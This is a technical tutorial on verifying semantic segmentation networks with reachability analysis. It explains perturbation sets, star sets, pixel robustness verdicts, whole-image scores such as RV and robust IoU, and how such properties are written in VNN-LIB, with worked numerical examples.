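# Verifying semantic segmentation networks with reachability analysis and abstract interpretation

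## Segmentation networks and what it means to verify one

A semantic segmentation network is a neural network that gives every pixel of an image a class label, such as road, car or pedestrian in a street scene, or kidney or background in a medical scan. Engineers use these networks in driving and medical imaging, where a wrong label can hurt someone, and small deliberate changes to an image can make the networks mislabel it. Formal verification is one response to this problem. A verifier (a program that reasons about the network mathematically) tries to prove which labels stay the same across an entire set of altered images, rather than testing the images one at a time.

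### From image to labels

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, set out the usual definition. An image x of height h and width w goes in, with nc channels per pixel (one for a grey image, three for a colour image). The last layer returns an array y of size h × w × L, where L is the number of classes. Each entry y(i, j, ℓ) is a logit, the raw score of class ℓ at pixel (i, j). The label of the pixel is the class with the highest logit:

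mask(i, j) = arg max over ℓ of y(i, j, ℓ)

A pixel with logits of 4.1 for road, 3.8 for pavement and −2.0 for car is labelled road, with a margin of 0.3 over pavement. Many networks end with a softmax, which turns logits into probabilities without changing which class comes first, so a verifier can stop at the logits.

If we flatten the input and output arrays into vectors, the network is a function f from n₀ = h·w·nc numbers to n = h·w·L numbers. The output size n grows quickly. In NNV's *Semantic Segmentation*, a tutorial for a neural network verification toolbox, the example network returns 180,224 values for a 128 × 128 image with 11 classes. Networks that segment a single object can use one score per pixel and a threshold, which is common for medical scans.

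### The layers of an encoder-decoder network

To label a pixel, a segmentation network needs context, because a grey patch could be road or wall depending on what surrounds it, and precise position, because neighbouring pixels can have different labels. An encoder-decoder network gets context by shrinking the image to a coarse representation, then enlarges that representation to recover position. *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) has become the standard example. It replaced an approach that classified each pixel separately from a patch around it, which was slow and forced a choice between large patches (more context) and small ones (better localisation).

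Most of the computation in U-Net is convolution. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, usually with a constant. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) shows that multiplying and adding up in this way is a matrix multiplication. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel fits into a 4 × 4 image in four positions. If the image is written as a list of 16 numbers and the output as a list of four, the convolution becomes a matrix with 4 rows and 16 columns, whose rows each hold the nine kernel weights and seven zeros. A convolution is therefore an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant.

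Batch normalisation is often placed next to a convolution. During training it rescales each channel using the mean and variance of the current batch of images. In the finished network those statistics are constants, so the layer multiplies each channel by one number and adds another, which is also an affine operation.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative value with zero and leaves other values unchanged. Without ReLUs, the network would be equivalent to multiplication by one large matrix.

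Pooling shrinks the array. U-Net uses max pooling, which halves the height and width by keeping the largest value in each 2 × 2 window. Average pooling takes the mean of each window instead. The mean is an affine function of the inputs and the maximum is not, which matters a good deal for verification, although it has little effect on accuracy in many networks.

The U-Net encoder repeats a block of two 3 × 3 convolutions, each followed by a ReLU, and then max pooling. The number of channels doubles at each downsampling step. The decoder increases the resolution again with transposed convolutions, which the U-Net paper calls up-convolutions. A transposed convolution uses the transpose of an ordinary convolution's matrix. In the example above, the transposed matrix has 16 rows and 4 columns, so it maps four values to sixteen. Each input value contributes to a 3 × 3 patch of the output, and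 the contributions add up where patches overlap.

Shrinking loses detail that enlarging cannot restore, so U-Net also has skip connections. The network stores the array from each encoder level and stacks it onto the decoder array of the same resolution. The next convolutions combine the two. A final 1 × 1 convolution maps the 64 channels at each pixel to one logit per class. The whole network has 23 convolutional layers. In the original design, the kernels never extend past the edge of the image, so the label map is smaller than the input by a constant border. Many later versions pad the image with zeros to keep the full size.

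Some segmentation networks avoid much of the shrinking by using dilated convolutions, which leave gaps between the weights of the kernel. With a dilation factor of 2, the nine weights of a 3 × 3 kernel span a 5 × 5 area. After three such layers in sequence, with factors 1, 2 and 4, each output value depends on 15 × 15 inputs, compared with 7 × 7 for three ordinary 3 × 3 layers. *Multi-Scale Context Aggregation by Dilated Convolutions* (Yu and Koltun, 2015) introduced a module that uses dilated convolutions to gather context without losing resolution. Like ordinary convolutions, dilated convolutions are affine.

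Of these layers, only ReLU and max pooling are not affine. Stuart and Duggirala (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, omitted pooling from the three-dimensional U-Net they trained to find kidneys, leaving ReLU as the only nonlinear layer before the final threshold.

### Perturbation sets

A proof of robustness always applies to one image and a specified set of altered versions of it, called the perturbation set. Two kinds of perturbation set are most common in work on segmentation.

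In the first, every pixel may change by up to a small amount ε, independently of the others. The NNV tutorial builds this set from two images, one with every value lowered by ε and one with every value raised by ε, both clipped to the pixel range of 0 to 1. It uses ε = 0.005, which is little more than one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary grey image. Its example is a 64 × 84 pixel image from M2NIST, a dataset that places several handwritten digits on one canvas. Even counting only whole grey steps, each of the 5,376 pixels has at least two possible values, so the set contains at least 2^5,376 images, which is too many to test individually.

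The second form goes by the name of unknown bounded adversarial attack. It adds to the image x a weighted sum of fixed noise images:

x_adv = x + λ₁·noise₁ + … + λᵣ·noiseᵣ, with each λᵢ between a lower and an upper bound

The verifier knows only the bounds on the attacker's coefficients λ. In the version that Pal, Lee and Johnson use for segmentation in *Benchmark*, the attack darkens bright pixels. The noise image is −1 wherever the pixel value exceeds a threshold d (they take d = 150 on the scale from 0 to 255) and 0 everywhere else. The coefficient ranges from 1 − Δ to 1, so every pixel above the threshold loses between 1 − Δ and 1 grey levels, and a larger Δ gives a larger set of images. The set does not include the original image unless Δ reaches 1. With Δ = 0.1, for instance, the proof covers images whose bright pixels are at least 0.9 grey levels darker, and compares their labels with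 those of the original.

The ε form is a special case of the second form, with a separate noise image for every pixel. The perturbation dimension, the number of input values that may change independently, separates the easy cases from the hard ones. If each pixel has its own coefficient, raising the threshold d lowers the dimension because fewer pixels can darken. If a single coefficient multiplies the entire noise image, the dimension is one, however many pixels change. Stuart and Duggirala give the realistic example of beam hardening, an X-ray artefact that makes the centre of a scan too dark. They model it with one noise image that fades from the centre to the edges and one coefficient for its strength.

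This makes it hard to compare results by the number of altered pixels, or by ε, alone. A proof about a thousand pixels covers a line of images if the pixels darken in step, but a thousand-dimensional box if they vary freely.

### The question for a pixel and for an image

Suppose the network gives pixel (i, j) the label c on the original image. Verifying that pixel means proving that its label stays c for every image in the perturbation set. In terms of logits, the margin y(i, j, c) − y(i, j, ℓ) must stay above zero for every such image and every other class ℓ. Because c is the network's own prediction, a proof does not establish that the label is correct, and a pixel on a pedestrian could provably keep the label "road".

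One way to verify a segmentation network is to compute the reachable set, which contains all outputs that the network can produce from the perturbation set, and to check the margins there. For a whole image, the verifier checks each pixel and produces a map that marks it as robust, non-robust or unknown, often with the percentage of robust pixels as a summary score. If one proof shows that pixel A keeps its label for every image in the perturbation set, and another shows the same for pixel B, then both pixels keep their labels together for every image in the set. However, three hundred pixels may each change label for some image in the set without any single image changing all three hundred, so the number of pixels without a proof can overstate the damage that a single attack could do.

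### Sound, complete and over-approximate

A single neuron is enough to explain the three words that describe how far one can trust a verifier. Stuart and Duggirala use the example of a voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) whose value before the ReLU is −1 + α, where α can lie anywhere between −2 and 2. The value ranges from −3 to 1 before the ReLU, so the exact reachable set after it is the interval [0, 1].

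Exact sets take a lot of computation in a deep network, so many verifiers enclose the ReLU curve in a simpler shape, such as a parallelogram. If v is the value before the ReLU, the parallelogram here has lower edge v/4 and upper edge (v + 3)/4. It contains every true output, but it also contains outputs as low as −0.75, which no input can produce. The interval [−0.75, 1] is an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more.

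Now let the output of this neuron be the logit of class A, and give a rival class B a constant logit b.

- With b = 1.2, class B wins for every α, and both intervals prove it, since neither goes above 1.
- With b = −0.5, class A wins for every α. The exact interval proves this. The over-approximation contains values such as −0.6, so it leaves the question open.
- With b = 0.5, the label does change. Class B wins at α = 0, where the logit of A is 0, and class A wins at α = 2, where it is 1. A tester who tried α = −2, −1, 0 and 1 would get a logit of 0 each time and might conclude that B is safe.

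A method is sound if its "robust" verdicts hold for every input in the perturbation set. Checking margins on an over-approximation is sound because the over-approximation contains every output that could break the property. The tester's conclusion in the third case is not sound, though testing can refute a claim of robustness by finding one counterexample. A method is complete if, with enough time and memory, it always proves or refutes the property. Checking the exact interval does so here, but checking the parallelogram leaves the second case undecided.

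Exact and over-approximate methods both existed for image classifiers before anyone turned to segmentation. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) introduced algorithms of both kinds for convolutional classifiers, but for real-world networks the perturbed input sets had to be small. Exact verification can require too much computation because each unstable ReLU, meaning one whose input can be negative or positive within the perturbation set, may force the verifier to split its set in two and follow both halves. A few dozen such units can already produce more pieces than a computer can handle, and segmentation networks can have thousands. Sound but incomplete methods are therefore the practical choice for most segmentation networks. A "robust" verdict from such a method is reliable, but "unknown" may mean either that the pixel is fragile or that the approximation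 is loose.

### Why methods for classifiers do not carry over unchanged

Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability*, wrote that nobody had yet considered robustness verification for semantic segmentation, although tools for classifiers were well developed. Part of the gap was missing support for layers that classifiers don't need, such as those that enlarge feature maps. Tran and colleagues had to add reachability analysis for transposed and dilated convolutions, which was probably the easier part because both are affine. Skip connections are more awkward because the two arrays they combine depend on the same perturbation, and a verifier that ignores this will include combinations of values that cannot occur.

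Tool support has also lagged. Stuart and Duggirala report that they could not get α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, to work on their three-dimensional U-Net, and that the verifier's developers confirmed they had never tested it on three-dimensional inputs.

Scale is the larger obstacle. Verifying an 11-class classifier on one image means showing that ten margins stay positive. The 128 × 128 image above has ten margins at each of 16,384 pixels, or 163,840 in all. Stuart and Duggirala make the same point about a scan of only 32 × 32 × 32 voxels, which requires 32,768 classifications. A street scene of 720 × 960 pixels with 12 classes, one of the larger cases in the NNV tutorial, has about 8.3 million logits. A method that starts afresh for each decision has to repeat its work for every pixel or voxel.

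The network's hidden layers are large too. A classifier usually narrows towards its output, but a decoder widens again, so its last layers work at full resolution and need correspondingly more memory. The kidney network of Stuart and Duggirala has about 460,000 ReLU units for an input of 32,768 voxels.

Pal and colleagues argue that the natural property to demand of a classifier, that its label never change, does not transfer directly to segmentation, because a cluster of pixels with the same label identifies an object, rather than any single pixel. Requiring that no pixel ever change its label would also fail on almost any image with objects in it, since the logits of neighbouring classes tend to be close along the boundaries. They instead define the property as a permitted range for a score over the whole image, such as the share of pixels that stay robust. Someone has to choose that range,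 and one that is right for a tumour outline is unlikely to suit a road.

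## Robust, non-robust and unknown pixels

Definitions of robust, non-robust and unknown pixels vary between papers, and a paper's scores for a whole image depend on the definitions it uses.

### The labels a pixel can take

A pixel that the network labels "road" on the original image may receive other labels as the input ranges over the perturbation set. Pal and colleagues call the set of labels it can receive its pixel-class reachable set. They compute this set by finding every class that could have the highest score at that pixel.

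If the reachable set of the logits is exact, the collection of labels is exact too. An over-approximation may add labels that the pixel never receives, but it cannot miss one. The verdict follows from what the computed collection contains:

- If it contains only the original label, the pixel is robust.
- If it does not contain the original label, the pixel is non-robust.
- If it contains the original label and at least one other, the pixel is unknown.

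"Robust" and "non-robust" are both proofs, because the true collection lies inside the computed one. "Unknown" covers everything else, and the truth behind it can be any of three things:

| Labels the pixel really takes | Verdicts a sound verifier can return |
|---|---|
| only "road" | robust or unknown |
| "road" and others | unknown |
| others, never "road" | non-robust or unknown |

A pixel is non-robust only if its label changes for every input in the perturbation set, which is impossible if the set includes the original image. The ε form always includes it, since every pixel may change by zero. With that form, a sound verifier will report no non-robust pixels, however fragile the network is. The darkening attack of Pal and colleagues leaves out the original image unless Δ reaches 1, so non-robust pixels can occur there. With a small Δ, they are the pixels that change label whenever the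 bright parts of the image darken by about one grey level.

### What "unknown" can hide

Hashemi and colleagues call a pixel robust if no allowed perturbation changes its label, non-robust if all of them do, and unknown if some do and others do not. But their procedure marks a pixel unknown whenever the computed bounds on the logits do not separate the classes. This can also happen at a robust pixel, so an unknown verdict does not establish that any allowed perturbation changes the label.

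Pal and colleagues call a pixel unknown when the verifier cannot give a guarantee for it, so the pixel may or may not be robust. This is the safer way to read any table of results from an approximate method, including those of Hashemi and colleagues.

"Robust" is also ambiguous, though less so. Hashemi and colleagues compare a pixel's label with the network's own prediction on the original image, whereas Pal and colleagues describe robust pixels in a footnote as those that keep their *correct* classification. The definitions differ for pixels that the network mislabels on the original image and continues to mislabel in the same way. The networks of Pal and colleagues label between 96.6% and 98.0% of pixels correctly, so the choice of definition could change the share of robust pixels by up to about three percentage points.

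An attack can show that some unknown pixels are non-robust by finding altered images that change their labels. *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* (2020) describes an attack as computing a single point of the reachable set. It also develops under-approximations, which are sets that lie entirely inside the reachable set. If such a set contains an output where a different class scores highest, some input produces that output.

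An "unknown" result can be a real failure. *Reachability-Based Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, 2024) compares exact and approximate analysis on VGG16, a large image classifier, using one photograph of a bell pepper and ten kinds of attack. Both analyses proved the network robust against five of them over a range of attack strengths. For two others, a pointwise attack and one based on the L-BFGS optimiser, exact analysis found the network not robust and approximate analysis could not decide, so both undecided cases were real failures. Pal could not generate two of the remaining attacks for this network, and both analyses ran out of memory on the last, a Gaussian blur. With one classifier and one photograph, this is weak evidence about the unknown pixels of a segmentation network, where loose approximation may well cause a larger share of the unknowns.

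Pal also writes that a robust result from approximate analysis does not always ensure robustness, but with a sound over-approximation it does.

### Comparing intervals and comparing differences

To reach a verdict, the verifier has to compare logits across the whole reachable set. Hashemi and colleagues do this with one interval per class. They project the reachable set onto each logit of the pixel, which gives the lowest and highest value that each class can reach, and pick the class with the largest lower bound. If that lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the other classes, the class wins everywhere, and the pixel is robust or non-robust depending on whether the winner is the original label. Otherwise the pixel is unknown. (Their reachable set is probabilistic, so "everywhere" carries a stated probability, but the comparison works the same way for a deterministic set.)

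Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues illustrate the test in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* with a pixel whose logits are 0.6923 for sky and 0.5236 for tree. Suppose each logit can move by up to 0.05 and no other class comes close. The intervals are then about [0.642, 0.742] and [0.474, 0.574], which do not overlap, so the pixel is robust. If each logit can move by up to 0.1, the intervals become [0.592, 0.792] and [0.424, 0.624], which overlap, so the pixel is unknown. The verdict changes when the movement reaches half the margin between the two classes, about 0.084.

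Overlapping intervals do not show that the label can change. Take two logits that depend on the same perturbation a, which lies between −1 and 1:

y₁ = 2 + a  and  y₂ = 1 + a

The logits y₁ and y₂ have intervals [1, 3] and [0, 2]. These overlap, so the interval test returns "unknown". But y₁ − y₂ is 1 for every a, so the first class always wins. The interval test in effect compares y₁ at a = −1 with y₂ at a = 1, and no single image has both values of a.

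A tighter test bounds the difference directly. For the original class c and each rival ℓ, the verifier computes a lower bound on y(i, j, c) − y(i, j, ℓ) over the reachable set, and the pixel is robust if all these bounds are above zero. Because

min (y_c − y_ℓ) ≥ min y_c − max y_ℓ,

exact bounds on the differences prove every pixel robust that exact intervals do, and often more. Now replace the second logit by 1 − a. The intervals are still [1, 3] and [0, 2], but the difference is 1 + 2a, and the second class wins whenever a is below −½. The interval test gives the same answer for a pixel that is perfectly safe and one that an attacker can flip.

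A pixel's logits in a segmentation network are likely to be correlated. In a U-Net, for example, the final 1 × 1 convolution computes them all from the same 64 numbers, so a disturbance in those numbers affects all the classes together.

The main burden of the difference test is the information the verifier must store. For the 128 × 128 image with 11 classes, the test needs 163,840 differences, while the interval test needs 360,448 interval ends. But to bound a difference tightly, the verifier must still have a record at the last layer of how each logit depends on each part of the perturbation. If it has kept only an interval for each logit, the difference test reduces to the interval test. A sensible compromise is to run the interval test first and compute differences only for the rival classes whose intervals overlap.

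Proving a pixel non-robust is harder, because the label may change to different classes for different inputs. Suppose the original class has a constant logit of 0, and two other classes have logits 0.1 + a and 0.1 − a, with a again between −1 and 1. One of these two logits is always at least 0.1, so the pixel never keeps its original label and is non-robust. But neither class has a higher logit than the original for every a, so the interval test and comparisons with one class at a time cannot prove this. The verifier has to check whether the original class can have a logit at least as high as both others at the same input. That would need a ≤ −0.1 and a ≥ 0.1, which is impossible.

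### Scores for a whole image

Tran and colleagues introduced three scores that summarise the pixel verdicts: the robustness value, robustness sensitivity and a robust version of intersection-over-union. Pal and colleagues use all three.

The robustness value (RV) is the percentage of robust pixels:

RV = 100% × N_robust / N_pixels

Robustness sensitivity (RS) divides the number of pixels without a proof of robustness by the number of input pixels under attack:

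RS = (N_non-robust + N_unknown) / N_attacked

Pal and colleagues describe RS as the average number of output pixels that one attacked input pixel affects. Since every pixel is robust, non-robust or unknown, RS also equals (1 − RV) × N_pixels / N_attacked, with RV written as a fraction. RS therefore adds only the number of attacked pixels to what RV already gives, and if the attack covers the whole image, RS is 1 − RV. RS can also fall while the number of pixels without a proof grows. If attacking a second pixel raises that number from two to three, RS drops from 2 to 1.5. Neither score distinguishes non-robust pixels from unknown ones, so neither depends on how an author defines those two terms.

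Intersection-over-union (IoU) is the usual accuracy measure for segmentation. For one class, it is the number of pixels that have the class in both of two label maps, divided by the number that have it in at least one. Robust IoU averages this over the classes, using the verified label map in place of the prediction. Pal and colleagues compare the verified map with the ground truth in their formula, but with the network's output on the original image in the property they ask verifiers to prove. This choice affects whether a network meets a fixed minimum. One of their networks for the multi-digit M2NIST images has a mean IoU of only 0.62 on ordinary test data, so against the ground truth it would typically fall short of a minimum of 0.8 even without an attack.

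### The 4 × 4 example

Pal and colleagues illustrate the scores with a 16-pixel image. Three pixels in the third column form the digit 1, and the other 13 are background. Two background pixels have the grey value 254, which the attacker may lower to 253. Pal and colleagues assume that this darkening makes the network label two background pixels as the digit 7.

Fourteen of the 16 pixels keep their label, so RV is 14/16 = 0.875. Two pixels change and two are under attack, so RS is 2/2 = 1. Pal and colleagues report a robust IoU of 0.6154 without showing the calculation, which we reconstruct here. The digit 1 keeps its three pixels, so its IoU is 1. The background loses two of its 13 pixels and gains none, so its IoU is 11/13, or about 0.846. The mean of these two is 0.923. We get the published figure only if we count the digit 7 as a third class. No pixel had that label originally and two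 have it now, so its IoU is 0/2 = 0, and the mean falls to 1.846/3 = 0.6154.

The formula of Pal and colleagues divides by the number of classes, which is eleven for these images (ten digits and the background). Eight of the digits appear in neither map, so their IoU is 0/0, which is undefined unless a convention assigns it a value.

| Classes in the average | Robust IoU |
|---|---|
| the digit 1 and the background | 0.923 |
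| the same and the digit 7 | 0.615 |
| all eleven, with absent classes counted as 1 | 0.895 |
| all eleven, with absent classes counted as 0 | 0.168 |

Pal and colleagues require a robust IoU of at least 0.8 in this example, so the same label map passes or fails depending on the convention. The convention also matters for unknown pixels, because they have no single label to put in the verified map. If the two pixels were unknown and the verifier treated "unknown" as a separate class, the result would again be 0.615. If it left them out of every class in the verified map, the result would be 0.923. A robust IoU is hard to interpret unless the convention is stated.

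The example also shows that definitions of "non-robust" differ. The upper bound of the input range is the original image, so both pixels keep their background label for at least one allowed input. Hashemi and colleagues' definition would therefore class them as unknown, although the network certainly mislabels them when the two bright pixels darken.

### What RV guarantees about one altered image

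An RV of 87.5% means every altered image keeps at least 87.5% of its original labels, and even the worst image may keep many more. For example, suppose a two-pixel image has a margin of 0.5 + a at one pixel and 0.5 − a at the other, with a between −1 and 1. Each pixel changes its label for some a, so RV is zero. But the margins add up to 1, so they cannot both be negative, and every altered image keeps at least one label.

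A loose verifier lowers RV further by leaving robust pixels unknown. An attack approaches from the other side, because any altered image it finds shows that the worst case is at least that bad. The quantities are therefore in a fixed order:

computed RV ≤ exact RV ≤ share kept in the worst altered image ≤ share kept in any image an attack finds

If a verifier proves 70% of the pixels robust and the best attack leaves 90% unchanged, the worst-case image keeps between 70% and 90% of its pixel labels. A tighter verifier can raise the lower bound, but no higher than the exact RV. Raising it further would require proving how many pixels can change together, which is a much larger problem than verifying 16,384 pixels separately.

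A network can score well on all three measures even when an attack removes a whole pedestrian from its output. Suppose a street scene of 128 × 128 pixels contains all eleven classes, and a pedestrian covers 8 × 16 = 128 pixels. An attack on 1,000 input pixels makes the network label the whole pedestrian as road, while every other pixel is robust. RV is then 99.2% and RS is 0.128. If the road originally covered 5,000 pixels, its IoU is 5,000/5,128, or 0.975. The pedestrian class has an IoU of 0 and the other nine have 1, so the mean is 0.907. All three scores meet the limits that Pal and colleagues set in their 4 × 4 example (RV of at least 0.9, robust IoU of at least 0.8, and RS of at most 0.8).

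RV and RS would be the same if 128 unknown pixels were scattered along the edges of buildings, where they would matter little. Computing RV for each object or class separates the two cases. The pedestrian's RV is 0%, which can be calculated from the existing pixel verdicts without further verification.

### Writing the property in VNN-LIB

Many verifiers take queries as text files in VNN-LIB, the query format of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. The network is in a separate file in ONNX, a common exchange format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the query language the formal meaning that version 1.0 lacked. A query is a list of assertions about the network's input and output values, and the verifier has to decide whether any single input makes them all true. To prove robustness, the user therefore writes a query that describes the failure,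 and the verifier has to show that no input satisfies it.

For a pixel with three classes, where Y_0 is the logit of the original class and only one input value may vary, the core of a query in the style of version 1.0 could look like this:

```
(assert (>= X_4 253))
(assert (<= X_4 254))
(assert (or (<= Y_0 Y_1) (<= Y_0 Y_2)))
```

The operator comes first, so the last line asserts that some other class has a logit at least as high as the original class's. Each comparison is linear in the logits, and verifiers for classifiers routinely answer such queries. A single query for the whole 128 × 128 image would join all 163,840 comparisons with one "or", so one flipped pixel would satisfy it. A verdict for each pixel therefore requires one query per pixel.

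Pal and colleagues write their segmentation property differently. For the 4 × 4 image they declare 16 outputs, one label per pixel, and assert that each equals its original label, for instance (== Y_0 10) for a background pixel. Under the semantics of Roy and colleagues, such a query is satisfied if at least one allowed image has all the original labels. The original image is in the input range, so it satisfies the query, and the result gives no information about the other images. Pal and colleagues wrote their listing in 2023, before the format had a formal semantics, so a tool could still read it the intended way, but only by a private convention.

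The other difficulty is that these outputs are labels, computed from the logits by an arg max that jumps from one class number to another as the logits cross. The class numbers also have no meaningful order, so a verifier that bounds a label between 7 and 10 includes the digits 8 and 9, even if neither was a possible label. The solution is to expand each equality into comparisons of logits. Label 10 at a pixel means that the logit of class 10 is at least as high as each of the other ten, so the 16 equalities become 160 linear inequalities on 176 logits.

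Their listing then constrains the scores themselves, with assertions such as (>= RV 0.9). No expansion into logits will help here. RV is not a number that the network produces for one input, because each pixel in the count has to keep its label for *every* input, and a VNN-LIB query asks only about the existence of one. The workable procedure is to run 16 queries, one for each pixel, and to count the proofs outside the format. (The limit on sensitivity is also unclear, since Pal and colleagues give it as 100 in the text and 0.8 in the listing. Their example, with a sensitivity of 1, meets one and fails the other.)

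One could instead ask whether a single altered image can change two or more of the 16 labels. This question concerns only one input, but VNN-LIB cannot convert true-or-false comparisons into numbers and add them up, so the user would have to list all 120 pairs of pixels in one large "or". For 16,384 pixels and a limit of 10%, the list would be too long to write out. Alternatively, the user could add layers to the network that count the changed labels, so that the query constrains one output. The verifier would then have to bound a step function at every pixel, which is still difficult.

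The input constraints in the 4 × 4 listing are also looser than the attack formula of Pal and colleagues. The two bright pixels have separate ranges from 253 to 254 and can darken independently. They should darken together, because the formula has a single coefficient. Asserting that X_4 and X_13 are equal would restore this, because both start at 254. With many noise images, it would be simpler to put an affine layer in front of the network that takes the coefficients as input and builds the image.

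The index in X_13 is easy to misread. Pal and colleagues number the pixels column by column, which puts this one in the second row and fourth column. A tool that counts row by row would instead perturb the pixel in the fourth row and second column. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB uses row and column indices, so the pixel becomes X[1,3], counting from zero. It still requires a separate index for every element, and the bounds alone for a grey 128 × 128 image take 32,768 comparisons. Reading such files can be slow. Daggitt (2025) reported in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* that the new version's parsers ran between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those of some existing solvers.

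Version 2.0 also requires each query to declare the number type that the proof covers. Many verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds at every step. Roy and colleagues allow the real-number treatment only if the query uses the type "real", which means accepting that the verdict may be unsound for the deployed network. The difference is probably harmless for a pixel deep inside a road, but at the edge of an object, where two logits can be almost equal, rounding alone could change the label of a pixel that the verifier has proved robust.

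## Star sets through convolution, pooling and upsampling layers

A verifier can bound the difference between two logits tightly only if it tracks how both depend on the same perturbation. A star set preserves this dependence by representing every value in a layer as a function of shared coefficients.

### Star sets and ImageStars

A star set has a centre c, generators v₁, …, vₘ and linear constraints Pα ≤ q on the coefficients α₁, …, αₘ. It contains every point

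x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Pα ≤ q

Each row of the matrix P and the matching entry of q give one linear inequality. In an ImageStar, the centre and the generators are images with the same height, width and number of channels. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition for vectors, images and videos. Only the shape of the arrays differs, so one procedure can propagate all three kinds of set through a layer.

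Take a grey image with four pixels in a row, (0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1), and let the first and third pixels each change by up to 0.2 in either direction. The perturbation set is a star set with

- c = (0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1)
- v₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) and v₂ = (0, 0, 1, 0)
- −0.2 ≤ α₁ ≤ 0.2 and −0.2 ≤ α₂ ≤ 0.2

In matrix form, P has the rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and every entry of q is 0.2. The set includes images whose third pixel is −0.1, which is not a valid grey value. Changing the last entry of q to 0.1 would remove these images. Constraints can also link the coefficients. For example, adding the row (1, 1) to P and the entry 0.2 to q requires α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0.2, so the two pixels cannot both brighten by the full amount.

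The darkening attack of Pal and colleagues already has this form. The original image is the centre, the noise image is the only generator, and the range of the coefficient supplies the constraints. The centre is only a reference point, so it need not belong to the set. Stuart and Duggirala use this in their darkening attack on kidney scans, where the centre is the scan with all bright voxels set to 0 and each of those voxels has its own generator. With ε = 0.005, a voxel of intensity 200 can take any value from 0 to 1. The attack therefore turns bright voxels almost black, a far larger change than the single grey level in the attack of Pal and colleagues, although both are called darkening.

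### Why affine layers are exact

An affine layer computes f(x) = Wx + b. Applied to a point of the star set, it gives

f(c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ) = (Wc + b) + α₁Wv₁ + … + αₘWvₘ

The right-hand side is a point in another star set. Its centre is f(c), the layer's output for c. Its generators are Wv₁, …, Wvₘ, which the verifier computes by running the layer on each original generator vᵢ with the constant b set to zero. The coefficients α stay the same, so the constraints Pα ≤ q don't change.

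The new set is exactly the layer's reachable set. The layer maps an input with coefficients α to the point of the new set with the same α, so the set includes every output. Each point of the new set also has some allowed α, and the input with that α produces it, so the set contains nothing else. The same argument applies to each further affine layer in a stack, so the analysis stays exact at any depth.

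The verifier must add the constant b only to the centre. If it also applied the full layer, including b, to the generators, it would wrongly add α₁b + … + αₘb to every output.

A star set with m generators takes m + 1 passes through the layer. That is two passes when a single coefficient darkens the whole image, and 5,377 when every pixel of a 64 × 84 image varies independently. The passes are ordinary tensor operations, which Stuart and Duggirala run on a graphics processor.

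### Convolution, normalisation and pooling by averages

Suppose a convolution with kernel (1, −1) and constant 0.5 slides along the four-pixel image. It subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from the pixel and adds 0.5, which gives three outputs:

(0.7 + α₁, 1.0 − α₂, 0.5 + α₂)

The new centre is (0.7, 1.0, 0.5) and the new generators are (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 1). The second generator had one non-zero entry and now has two, with opposite signs, because the third pixel is added in one difference and subtracted in the other. In an image, a 3 × 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time can spread a single changed pixel over nine positions in every output channel.

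Batch normalisation, once training is over, computes

y = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

for each channel, where μ and σ² are the stored mean and variance, γ and β are learned numbers, and ε here is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The whole formula applies to the centre. The generators only need the factor γ/√(σ² + ε). If that factor is 4, a change of 0.2 before the layer becomes a change of 0.8 after it. This step is exact only for the stored statistics, because dividing by a standard deviation that itself depends on the input is not affine.

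Average pooling takes the mean of each window in the centre and in every generator. If only one pixel in a 2 × 2 window can change, by up to 0.2, the mean can change by up to 0.05, but if all four pixels can rise by 0.2 together, the mean can also rise by 0.2.

### Upsampling and dilation

The transposed convolution in Stuart and Duggirala's U-Net turns each voxel into a block that doesn't overlap the others. In other networks the blocks can overlap, and one output then depends on several inputs. For example, a kernel of three ones that moves two positions per input value turns the pair (a, b) into (a, a, a + b, b, b). If a depends on α₁ and b on α₂, the middle output depends on both coefficients. The map from inputs to outputs is still linear, so running the layer on the centre and the generators remains exact. The same holds for simpler upsampling that repeats values or interpolates between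 them with fixed weights.

A dilated convolution is equivalent to an ordinary convolution whose larger kernel has zeros in the gaps, as *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques Applied to Semantic Segmentation* (2017) explains. A verifier that handles ordinary convolution can therefore handle the dilated kind by filling in the zeros, although skipping them is faster. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* included the dilation factor as a parameter in its exactness result for convolution, a year before Tran and colleagues applied reachability analysis to segmentation.

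### A four-pixel segmentation network

The four-pixel image is small enough for a complete proof by hand. The network classifies each pixel as object or background. It averages the pixels in pairs, and a transposed convolution then copies each average twice to produce the object logits. The background logit is fixed at 0.3 for every pixel.

| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Input | 0.8 + α₁, 0.6, 0.1 + α₂, 0.1 |
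| After average pooling | 0.7 + 0.5α₁, 0.1 + 0.5α₂ |
| Object logits | 0.7 + 0.5α₁, 0.7 + 0.5α₁, 0.1 + 0.5α₂, 0.1 + 0.5α₂ |
| Background logits | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |

On the original image, where both coefficients are zero, the network labels the first two pixels as object and the last two as background. For the first two, the margin of object over background is 0.4 + 0.5α₁, which has a minimum of 0.3 at α₁ = −0.2. For the last two, the margin of background over object is 0.2 − 0.5α₂, which has a minimum of 0.1 at α₂ = 0.2. All four margins stay above zero, so every pixel is robust and RV is 100%.

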